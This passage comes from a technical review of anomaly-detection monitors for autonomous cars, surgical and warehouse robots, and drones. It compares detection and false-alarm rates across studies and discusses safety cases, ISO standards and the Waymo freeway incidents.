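Performance fluctuates from round to round, which makes it hard to know when to stop. Kim and colleagues count how many examples move between the lower and upper halves of the score ranking in each round, and keep the round with the fewest moves. On average, this achieved 58.7% of the improvement possible with the best round, which can't be identified without labels.

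Because β is the median, half of the examples always get a weight of 0.5 or less, even in a clean recording. In driving data, examples from night driving or a rarely used tunnel could lose most of their influence along with the attacks, and the monitor would then raise more false alarms in those conditions.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows the detector can lower an attack's anomaly score. Cai and Koutsoukos tested this on their monitor for the simulated brake. It missed at least 76 of 100 runs of an attack designed using knowledge of the monitor, although at its best setting it had missed none of the backwards feeds.

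Almost all the other results come from fixed attacks, which the testers chose without regard to the detector's weaknesses. These include the lines painted on the road in CARLA and, judging by the published description, the altered pixels in the April 2026 benchmark of driving images. If a monitor misses none of 92 random runs in the rain, an engineer can calculate an upper limit on its miss rate in similar rain. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose attacks at random and can repeat whichever one works. Against such an attacker, an operator can expect a detection rate no higher than the monitor's lowest rate on any tested attack, and the true rate may be far lower. The false alarm rate on normal traffic is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the attacks.

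## Tests on real robots and drones

A real robot's camera picks up glare, a cable-driven surgical tool doesn't go exactly where the program sends it, and a rope bends differently depending on how it lies. Few simulators include such details. Researchers can record successful runs under these conditions without damaging anything, then train a monitor on the recordings to recognize normal operation. They also need failures to test the monitor, and they usually had to cause those themselves.

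### From rebuilding an image to predicting the next one

An autoencoder receives the image it has to rebuild, so it can give an anomaly a low score by copying it. A world model is a network that predicts future observations from earlier ones and, in most versions, from the robot's commands. It makes each prediction before it receives the image, so it cannot copy the image. Its squared prediction error can serve as the anomaly score, as in the monitor for replayed camera images. Suppose a gripper holds a cable 10 cm above a table and receives a command to lift it by 2 cm, but the cable slips and stays at 10 cm. An autoencoder rebuilds the image well because a cable at that height is ordinary. The world model predicted 12 cm, so its squared error is 4 cm².

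A network trained to predict the next video frame can achieve a small error by repeating the current one, because successive frames are so alike. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, discourage this with a training loss that favours predictions closer to the next frame than to the current one. Their robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, points a camera at gauges in an office and an industrial site. The full system also includes a model trained on known failures, but they report separately how well the model trained on successful videos detected 53 anomalous videos with glare, shadows or blur.

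They calibrated that model on 45 successful videos. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the prediction error flagged 94% of the anomalies and the reconstruction error flagged 53%. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to their pretrained image compressor, which was built for reconstruction and so reconstructs anomalies well too. The threshold mattered just as much. At the 95th percentile, the prediction error caught 87% of the anomalies, and at the highest calibration score it caught none, because one successful video had scored at least as high as every anomaly.

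In recorded videos, the prediction error crossed its 95th-percentile threshold an average of 1.8 seconds before a human observer noticed the anomaly. In the live test, one classification took about three minutes, mostly because the robot had to send its images to an outside computer.

### A two-armed robot in a data centre

More than one next image can be normal, for instance when a robot may grasp a cable from either side. Ward and colleagues therefore trained a world model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the compressed next image. This gives two anomaly scores, the prediction error and the average standard deviation, which they call uncertainty. The uncertainty measures whether the recent history looks familiar, regardless of what happens next, but nothing in the training forces it to be high on unfamiliar histories.

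The robot plugs in cables while a technician steers it from more than 7,000 miles away. The researchers used 83 successful runs for training and validation and randomly split another 14 into seven for calibration and seven for testing. They also used nine failed runs, most of them dropped cables. The table shows averages over 32 such splits. The threshold was meant to accept 85% of successful runs.

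| Score | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 95.1% | 12.1% |
| World-model prediction error | 87.5% | 11.7% |
| Density of image features (normalizing flow) | 91.3% | 13.2% |
| Distance to the nearest normal embedding | 55.2% | 19.3% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 45.8% | 19.4% |
| Smoothness of the motion | 25.3% | 35.3% |
| Random numbers | 25.7% | 44.7% |

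The autoencoder and the embedding distance missed about half of the failures, a gap too large for the small test set alone to explain. The order of the top three is much less certain. Every division used the same nine failures, so the difference between 95.1% and 91.3% is about a third of one failure. Even a monitor that caught all nine could have a true miss rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence. With seven calibration runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/8, or 12.5%, per run.

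Ward and colleagues give no average delay. In one plotted run, the uncertainty rose sharply before the cable fell, while the grippers still visibly held it. It also rose during aborted attempts to grasp the cable, which were rare in the training data but were not failures. All the scores ran at more than nine steps a second on a computer with a data-centre graphics processor.

### A surgical robot calibrated on 19 runs per task

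Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, argue that uncertainty doesn't account for the observed outcome. Their world model learns to turn random noise into the compressed image expected four steps later, given earlier images and the commands in between. The monitor runs this process backwards to turn each newly observed image into a noise vector, whose squared length is the anomaly score. If the image fits the history and the commands, the vector resembles a typical draw from a standard normal distribution; otherwise, it tends to be longer.

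The monitor was tested on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot, which pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt (a small tube). A network trained on 100 demonstrations per task controlled the robot. The threshold for each task was the highest score from 19 successful runs, chosen to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% per run. The test set had 80 failed runs and 40 successful ones. One kind of failure, a frozen camera image, strongly affects the comparison, so the table also gives the results without it. All image-based scores use images from a camera near the tool.

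| Score | Failures detected, of 80 | Without frozen camera, of 70 | False alarms, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model run backwards | 76 | 67 | 0 |
| The same, without the commands | 67 | 65 | 1 |
| World-model prediction error | 37 | 35 | 6 |
| World-model uncertainty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Density of single observations | 70 | 69 | 1 |
| Novelty of single observations | 67 | 67 | 1 |
| Disagreement among three control networks | 32 | 32 | 1 |
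| Vision-language model | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The uncertainty score performed best in the data centre test but worst in this one. Huang and colleagues had to adapt it, using the spread of 16 sampled predictions instead of a standard deviation that the network outputs directly. Even with this change, the result shows that a score that works well with one world model may not work well with another.

The commands mattered most when the camera froze. A still image is normal for a robot standing still, but not for one that has just received a command to move. The monitor detected nine of the ten frozen cameras with the commands and only two without them. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, a simple dedicated check could also catch this fault. When this fault is excluded, scores based on one observation at a time did as well as the world model on the real robot. The world model's much larger advantage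 in the headline results, 95.6% against 61.9% for the density score, comes mainly from two simulated tasks.

Most of the 80 failures were also staged. The researchers opened the gripper, held the tissue in place, moved the shunt or put a stray needle in view. The other ten, all misaligned insertions, happened without intervention. The world model detected eight of them, while the density and novelty scores detected all ten. Across the real and simulated tasks combined, the world model detected 98.7% of induced failures and 87.8% of natural ones.

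The average delay over all tasks was 0.98 seconds, including computing time. On the real robot it ranged from 0.07 seconds for lost tissue to 1.7 seconds for a frozen camera. There were no false alarms in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.2% per run. When Huang and colleagues trained the model from four random starting points, the false alarm rate over all tasks averaged 4.7%, compared with 2.5% in their main result.

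The camera's position made a large difference. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the same method detected all 40 tissue failures but only 23 of the 40 shunt failures. Surgeons often cannot choose the view, so a clinical system might not perform as well as the method did with the camera near the tool.

### Unfamiliar images and uncertain plans

A robot can often finish its task despite an unfamiliar scene. FIPER, the failure predictor by Römer and colleagues, therefore raises an alarm only when it detects two warning signs.

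The first sign is novelty in the camera images. Two networks receive the same image features. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs, which tends to be larger for images unlike those in training. Deep SVDD trains its network towards the same point for every input. Here the target varies with the input, so a network that collapsed to a constant output would have a large error.

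The second sign is uncertainty about what to do. The robot's control network can generate many possible plans for the same image. FIPER sorts the planned positions into cells and computes the entropy,

E = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of plans in each cell. Suppose half of the plans pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half pass 10 cm to the right. The entropy is 1 bit, and the variance is 100 cm². If the plans instead spread evenly over eight cells between those two positions, the entropy rises to 3 bits, but the variance falls to about 33 cm². Variance would therefore treat a clear choice between two routes as more uncertain than having no clear route at all.

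FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and compares each sum with a threshold. Römer and colleagues tested it on an arm that folds a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot that pushes a chair under a table. Each task had 10 successful runs for calibration and 20 test runs. Half of the rope runs and about two thirds of the chair runs succeeded.

| Monitor | Rope: failures detected | Rope: successes flagged | Chair: failures detected | Chair: successes flagged |
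|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 100% | 30% | 100% | 7% |
| Image novelty alone | 77% | 33% | 98% | 39% |
| Plan entropy alone | 100% | 36% | 100% | 40% |
| Density of image features | 54% | 24% | 100% | 17% |
| Distance to the nearest cluster of embeddings | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

(Each monitor has its own window length and type of threshold, which is why FIPER can detect more failures than image novelty alone.)

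All the test runs began from altered positions or with the rope twisted about its own axis, so even the successful ones were unfamiliar. The embedding distance flagged every successful chair run. These results measure how well a monitor tolerates harmless novelty. A false alarm guarantee doesn't cover them, because it applies only to runs like the calibration runs. The twisted rope is a good example of what testing on hardware adds, because it looks normal until the robot lays down one end and the rope springs back.

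On average, FIPER raised an alarm about 23 steps into a rope run of at most 70 steps, and six steps into a chair run of at most 22. These times count from the start of the run, so they don't show how long the monitor took to react once something had gone wrong. Römer and colleagues also chose the window lengths and threshold type based on results across all the test environments, which gives every monitor some advantage it wouldn't have in a new environment.

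### Normal for this manoeuvre

A healthy drone's sound changes with its manoeuvre. Suppose its main tone is near 200 Hz in a hover and near 240 Hz in forward flight, and a damaged propeller produces 240 Hz in a hover. A monitor that estimates p(x), where x is the sound, accepts this tone because 240 Hz is common over all flights. A monitor that estimates p(x | c), where c is the manoeuvre, can flag 240 Hz as abnormal for a hover.

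Ali, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones*, applied this idea to an autoencoder that rebuilds two-second sound recordings, represented as images of frequency over time. The network receives the drone model and one of six directions of motion as extra inputs. These also set a scale γ and an offset β for its internal features h,

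y = γ(c)·h + β(c),

so one network can rebuild each manoeuvre differently. A separate network first removes noise from the recording.

The recordings come from microphones mounted on three models of drone. The researchers set aside some of the 5,400 normal recordings to choose the threshold and trained the autoencoder on the rest. They tested it on another 1,080 recordings, about half of them from drones with cut propeller blades or deformed motor caps. The table gives the AUROC.

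| Detector | Noisy sound | After noise removal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.561 | 0.586 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.602 | 0.648 |
| Contrastive method | 0.571 | 0.706 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.605 | 0.782 |
| 18 one-class support vector machines | 0.666 | 0.832 |
| 18 Gaussian mixtures | 0.688 | 0.865 |
| Autoencoder with manoeuvre input | 0.827 | 0.884 |

Each set of 18 has one detector for each combination of drone model and direction. On noisy sound, the manoeuvre input raised the autoencoder's score from near chance to 0.827, whereas using 18 support vector machines instead of one added only 0.061. The noise-removal network also receives the manoeuvre, so some of the improvement in the right-hand column may come from that information, even for detectors that don't receive it themselves.

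Ali and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of held-out normal scores, which should give 5% false alarms. Without noise removal, the monitor flagged 4.6% of normal recordings but detected only 29.3% of faulty ones. With noise removal, it detected 90.7% of faulty recordings but flagged 29.6% of normal ones, or about 530 false alarms per hour of flight. The false alarm rate was far above 5% only with noise removal, so the noise-removal network may behave differently on new recordings. Ali and colleagues prefer the version with noise removal because a missed fault can be more serious than a false alarm, but a pilot who gets a false alarm every seven seconds would soon ignore them.

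After a two-second recording, a small onboard computer takes about 20 milliseconds to compute a score. The recordings come from drones in an echo-free chamber, with background noise mixed in afterwards, so the monitor is still untested with wind blowing over the microphone in outdoor flight. It also needs the correct manoeuvre as an input, but a diagonal climb fits none of the six directions.

What is normal for a robot arm also depends on the phase of the task. Empty grippers are normal before a robot picks up a cable, but not halfway through plugging it in. In the run plotted by Ward and colleagues, the uncertainty returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view, because the scene again looked as it had before the robot started. A monitor with a short memory therefore has to keep its alarm on after a failure or receive the task phase as an input. Huang and colleagues suggest adding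 the phase or a longer memory for procedures such as suturing.

A time-varying threshold is a simple substitute for knowing the task phase, but it fits poorly when runs reach the grasp at different times. In the surgical tests, replacing constant thresholds with time-varying ones removed the few false alarms from the camera near the tool but lowered detection across all tasks from 95.6% to 87.5%.

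Conditioning on recent images can also hide a failure, because if those images are already abnormal, the next one may follow from them as expected. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested an alarm that went off when either the world model's score or a density score for single observations exceeded its threshold. With the fixed camera, this raised the detection rate over all tasks from 46.2% to 64.1% without adding any false alarms in 80 successful runs.

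### Robots that perform many tasks

Each of these manipulation monitors learned a fixed task, but newer control networks can follow instructions for many tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes two copies of such a network on the same data in different orders. The anomaly score is the disagreement between the copies over the robot's actions, similar to the score from the ensembles that monitored steering in the driving simulator.

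A robot arm placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls and put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background. The thresholds came from ten successful runs per task. The average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes accepted was 73% with two copies and 78% with four. Across the real and simulated tasks, disagreement between copies accepted 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for the density of observations and 54% for their novelty. A piece of fruit in the background makes the image unusual without necessarily changing how the robot should pick up a bowl.

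Two extra copies added 89 milliseconds to each computation of the robot's next actions, and four added 251. World models have the same problem. *Foresight* (2026) uses one to monitor long tasks, after training on runs labelled as successes or failures. According to the paper, the computation required makes it hard to run on the robot itself, particularly when the task demands fast reactions.

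## Recorded driving, trial vehicles and safety cases

Researchers can use recordings of real traffic to calculate how wrong the driving software was on each frame. They can then check whether it makes more errors when its input is unfamiliar, which is the assumption behind using a monitor trained only on nominal data.

### Novelty and errors in lane maps

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, checked this for two networks. The first, LaneSegNet, draws a map of the lanes around a car from the images of seven cameras. To measure novelty, the researchers reduced the network's internal features to 128 numbers and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the reduced features of the training frames. The anomaly score is a frame's negative log-likelihood under this mixture, so computing it requires no examples of errors.

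To define failure, they paired predicted lanes within 25 m of the car with real ones and measured the average distance between the lanes in each pair. A frame counts as a failure if the mean of these distances over all pairs exceeds 0.5 m. Lanes that the network missed or invented do not affect this mean, and frames without any pair are excluded, so the test may omit some of the worst maps.

The table compares novelty with supervised monitors, which learned from training frames with known errors. The test used 4,439 other frames.

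| Information the monitor receives | Type | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | Novelty | 0.679 |
| Features arranged as a view from above | Novelty | 0.729 |
| Both kinds of features | Supervised | 0.780 |
| The predicted lanes only | Supervised | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and both kinds of features | Supervised | 0.811 |

Unfamiliar features were associated with larger errors, but using them to reject frames improved the average map only slightly. At the chosen threshold, the better novelty monitor flagged 16% of the frames, which had a mean error of 0.66 m. Rejecting them lowered the mean error from 0.50 m to 0.47 m. Choosing that threshold also required frames with known errors.

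The best monitor used only properties of the finished map, such as the length and curvature of the lanes and the network's confidence in them. Adding the internal features changed its AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008), so they brought no measurable benefit.

### A planner whose errors look ordinary

The second network, VAD, plans a car's path for the next three seconds as six points, half a second apart. Advani and colleagues compared these plans with the paths human drivers took in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. A plan counted as a failure if its points lay more than 2 m from the human path on average, or if it would have caused a collision that the human path avoided. Of the 5,119 plans, 1,606 (31%) failed.

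Novelty of the image features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level, and novelty of the view from above reached 0.526. A supervised monitor reached 0.844 using the planner's features, so those features contained much more information about the failures.

Part of the reason may be how failure is defined. If the planner keeps driving at 10 m/s while the human slows to 8 m/s, the six pairs of points are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m apart, an average of 3.5 m, and the plan fails. At 2 m/s, the same 20% difference in speed gives an average of only 0.7 m. Such a failure depends on the car's speed and can happen on a street that looks ordinary. The image features were also averaged over the whole picture, so one unusual object changes them little.

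Supervised monitors that received only the vehicle's state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path did better than those that received the planner's internal features. The table gives their AUROC under six definitions of failure.

| Failure | Internal features | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance over 2 m, or a new collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
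| Average distance over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways distance over 1 m after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Direction of travel off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Contact with the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Advani and colleagues raise an objection to the first four rows. Whether a plan fails depends on its distance from the human path, and one of the monitors receives that plan, so that monitor's success could be partly circular. The last two definitions avoid this problem because they depend on the positions of other road users and of the road's edge, which that monitor doesn't receive. Even with these definitions, internal features brought no measurable advantage. The AUROC was much lower for near misses than for distance from the human path, so a monitor that predicts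 disagreement with a human driver well may predict danger poorly.

The result for direction of travel is also misleading, but for a different reason. The driving command alone scored 0.795, because plans go wrong more often in turns. Among sharply curved paths, all the monitors performed near chance. They had mostly learned to distinguish turning from driving straight, which doesn't help judge the current plan when the car is already turning.

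When risk is scored from state, command and path, rejecting the riskiest fifth of plans would reduce the failure rate from 31% across all plans to 17% among those left. That fifth contains about 57% of all failures. The car in the recordings followed none of these plans, so the test can't show whether rejecting them would have prevented an accident.

These supervised monitors learned from labelled errors, so they cannot replace a monitor that has to work without them, but they do set a standard for judging one. A designer who proposes to monitor a network's internal features should first test whether a simple check of its outputs works as well.

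Other work suggests that errors on real roads often occur in familiar scenes. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) compared two models that had learned the same task in different ways to look for failures in real-world data, and found failures most often in seemingly normal situations. In the driving simulator, SelfOracle also missed many failures of flawed networks in good weather.

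### Monitoring the tracks of other road users

A monitor can also check the output of the perception software. In *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026) monitor each detected object's track, a record of its position, speed and orientation over time. Running a lidar detector on the nuScenes recordings produced 18,253 tracks for training and 3,841 for testing.

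Training requires no anomaly labels. The program hides four time steps of a track, and a network computes embeddings of the rest. A small second network uses these embeddings to predict those of the hidden steps. A slowly updated copy of the first network computes the target embeddings from the complete track, and the slow updates help prevent collapse.

To create anomalies, the researchers added about 5 m/s to an object's speed at a single time step. They then applied three standard outlier detectors separately to the raw tracks and the embeddings.

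| Outlier detector | AUROC, raw tracks | AUROC, embeddings | Detected at 1% false alarms, raw tracks | Detected at 1% false alarms, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles to other examples | 0.594 | 0.877 | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| Local density | 0.521 | 0.861 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.698 | 0.791 | 14.8% | 11.4% |

The embeddings clearly help the first two detectors. With the Gaussian mixture, they raise the AUROC but lower the detection rate at the strict threshold a fleet operator would need.

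The artificial errors are also rather simple. A tracked car appears to gain 18 km/h in one half-second step and lose it in the next. That is an acceleration of 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage. A fixed limit on acceleration might catch many of these errors, but Fertig and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. Real tracking errors, such as two pedestrians exchanging identities, may look different.

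The false alarm rate here is the share of normal tracks that the detector flags. Suppose a fleet records a million tracks a day and one in 1,000 contains an error of this kind. At the 1% threshold, the first detector would find 234 of the 1,000 errors and also flag 9,990 normal tracks, so about 2% of its alarms would be correct. That is too few for the alarms to be used for braking, but Fertig and colleagues intend them for later analysis by the manufacturer, where a reviewer can discard the false ones and add the rest to the training or test data.

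### Two demonstrations in a car park

A monitor that acts on the car has to work with the rest of its safety system. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose a design with two monitors:

- The function monitor compares the objects reported by several perception networks. It considers only objects inside a safe zone around the car, which grows with speed and depends on the steering angle and braking distance. If the networks disagree by more than a limit derived from a hazard analysis, the system excludes the inconsistent ones.
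- The anomaly monitor detects unfamiliar scenes in camera images, for example with an autoencoder. After an alarm, the car is supposed to switch to a simpler lidar program that groups points into objects and classifies them by fixed rules about shape and size.

When the car can't resolve a problem by itself, an operator in a remote control centre receives its camera and lidar data. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, steer the car remotely or send someone to it.

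The researchers installed both monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 and tested each separately in a car park. To test the function monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network detected a truck, while the lidar network detected no vehicle. The car made an emergency stop when the box entered the safe zone. This result is encouraging because the billboard tests showed that a novelty monitor has difficulty detecting a picture of a familiar object. With only two networks, however, a majority vote cannot settle which one is right.

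To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the perception network on the recorded images, after which it recognised the person as a pedestrian. On the second encounter, the monitor raised no alarm and triggered no emergency stop.

Aslam and colleagues present this as successful learning, and for the perception network it is. But a person on the ground is in just as much danger after retraining, and the monitor no longer responds to them. The car's safety then depends on the perception network detecting the person and the planner braking. An operator who retrains on every alarm should therefore test detection and braking together before accepting that the monitor no longer responds.

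The paper's abstract mentions extensive vehicle testing, but the evaluation consists of these two scenarios and gives no false alarm rate, miss rate or detection delay. Aslam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the switch to the lidar program, and they plan quantitative tests on public roads.

### What a monitor adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Engineers derive requirements for each component from the hazards of the whole system and then show that the component meets them. In the review by Hodge and colleagues, anomaly detection supports this argument at several stages.

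Before release, a detector can reveal parts of the operational design domain that the training data cover poorly. Engineers can then collect more data or restrict the domain. During operation, a monitor can check whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. It should record any violations, because a pattern of them may mean the engineers have to revise the case.

Hodge and colleagues insist on measurable requirements, such as a stated false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, rather than a demand for a "robust" detector. For a moving car, the requirement must also give a unit for the false alarm rate and a time limit for detecting a fault. An engineer might specify at most one false alarm per 100 hours of normal driving and an alarm within half a second of a given fault. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets the false alarm limit takes about 300 hours of normal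 driving without a false alarm, if false alarms occur independently.

Their review also gives several reasons for caution:

- A detection rate is a property of the monitor, and most studies do not follow the effect of unfamiliar input through to the behaviour of the whole system. A monitor that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong in the one case that leads to a serious accident.
- Some novelty is irrelevant to the task. A robot that has trained under white ceilings should be able to avoid obstacles under a black one, but a general novelty detector may raise an alarm.
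- Few papers report computing times, and even fewer report the worst case. The median of 37 ms for one version of the simulated brake's monitor doesn't show how long the slowest frame took.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, add that a monitor has to keep the system available as well as safe. A car that stops for every shadow might never hit anyone, but it would be unusable.

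### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, for example when a working camera network fails to recognise an unusual vehicle. According to Fertig and colleagues, ISO 21448 prescribes monitoring customers' cars on public roads after release to find potentially dangerous situations that earlier tests missed. A monitor can contribute to this by recording unusual tracks for later review, even if it never triggers braking.

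Aslam and colleagues object that both standards assume complete specifications, which are often impossible to write for a network that learns from examples. Engineers can require the car to detect pedestrians, but they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Monitoring during operation partly compensates, because it can reveal cases that nobody specified.

There is also no agreed way to test the monitors. Hodge and colleagues call for a standard that defines metrics and methods for verifying OOD detection in autonomous systems. Until one exists, an engineer who includes a detection rate in a safety case has to justify the choice of test anomalies as well as the rate.

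### Slow down, hand over or stop

An alarm helps only if the car has a safer option. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the system should do immediately after an alarm, how to assess the alarm's effect and how to correct its cause.

Slowing down is the mildest response. It gives the car more time to interpret the scene and shortens its stopping distance. In the braking example, slowing from 97 km/h to 57 km/h reduces that distance from about 52 m to 18 m. It suits an alarm that is probably false or whose cause may soon pass, such as spray from a truck. However, sudden slowing can surprise the driver behind.

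Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control to a human can be dangerous when the situation demands a fast reaction. The same applies to a remote operator. A car at 97 km/h travels about 270 m in the ten seconds an operator might need to understand the scene. A handover is therefore more suitable after the car has slowed or stopped.

Emergency braking is fast and needs no human, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that it may be unsafe on a motorway. A false alarm there creates a hazard. The car had no traffic behind it when it stopped in the car park, so that stop provides no evidence about this risk.

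Another option is to switch to a simpler controller, as in the design by Aslam and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues consider this hard for complex vehicles, because few simple controllers can interpret their surroundings without machine learning. A program that relies on fixed shapes may also misclassify the unusual object that caused the alarm.

The right response to an alarm also depends on its cause. If fog or a failed camera has degraded the image, the system may be able to restore the image or use another sensor. If the scene contains a kind of object that the network has no category for, Ferreira and colleagues advise against relying on a better prediction. The car should then keep clear of the object without having to identify it.

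### Familiar objects on a closed freeway

A hazard can consist of familiar things, as incidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis show. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November.

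The department gave repeated incidents of vehicles driving into construction zones as its reason, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. The new order will stay in force until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The company stressed that the incidents at the construction site caused no injuries or collisions, and it temporarily restricted its freeway driving elsewhere, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

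Waymo said earlier in the year that its fleet drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The company had recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones, and some of those incidents began when a car drove past ramp closure signs, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

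The published accounts don't describe what anomaly monitors the cars carried or whether any raised an alarm, so the incidents aren't evidence of how well any particular monitor works. But they illustrate a limit of using novelty as a warning sign. Cones, signs and work vehicles are normal in nominal recordings that include thousands of construction zones, and the danger comes from the car being on the wrong side of them. Detecting this would require a monitor that represents the relation between the closure and the car's path, or a separate rule against entering a closed road.

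### What operators publish

No operator appears to publish how often its anomaly monitors raise alarms, what share of those alarms are false, or how long before a hazard they occur. Companies with testing permits in California must report mileage and disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or another concern. The California DMV reports more than 9 million test miles for the year to 30 November 2025.

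Disengagements are a poor substitute for alarm statistics. A driver may take over when the monitor has raised no alarm, or leave the car in control during a false alarm. The number of disengagements also depends on how cautious the drivers are.

California's required tests could provide better data. Under newly approved rules, a manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and submit "a structured safety case", according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. At an average of 30 mph, each phase lasts about 1,700 hours, more than enough to check a claim of one false alarm an hour.

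Missed hazards are much harder to measure. If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 miles, a fleet would encounter it about five times in each phase. Even if a monitor detected all five, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 45%.
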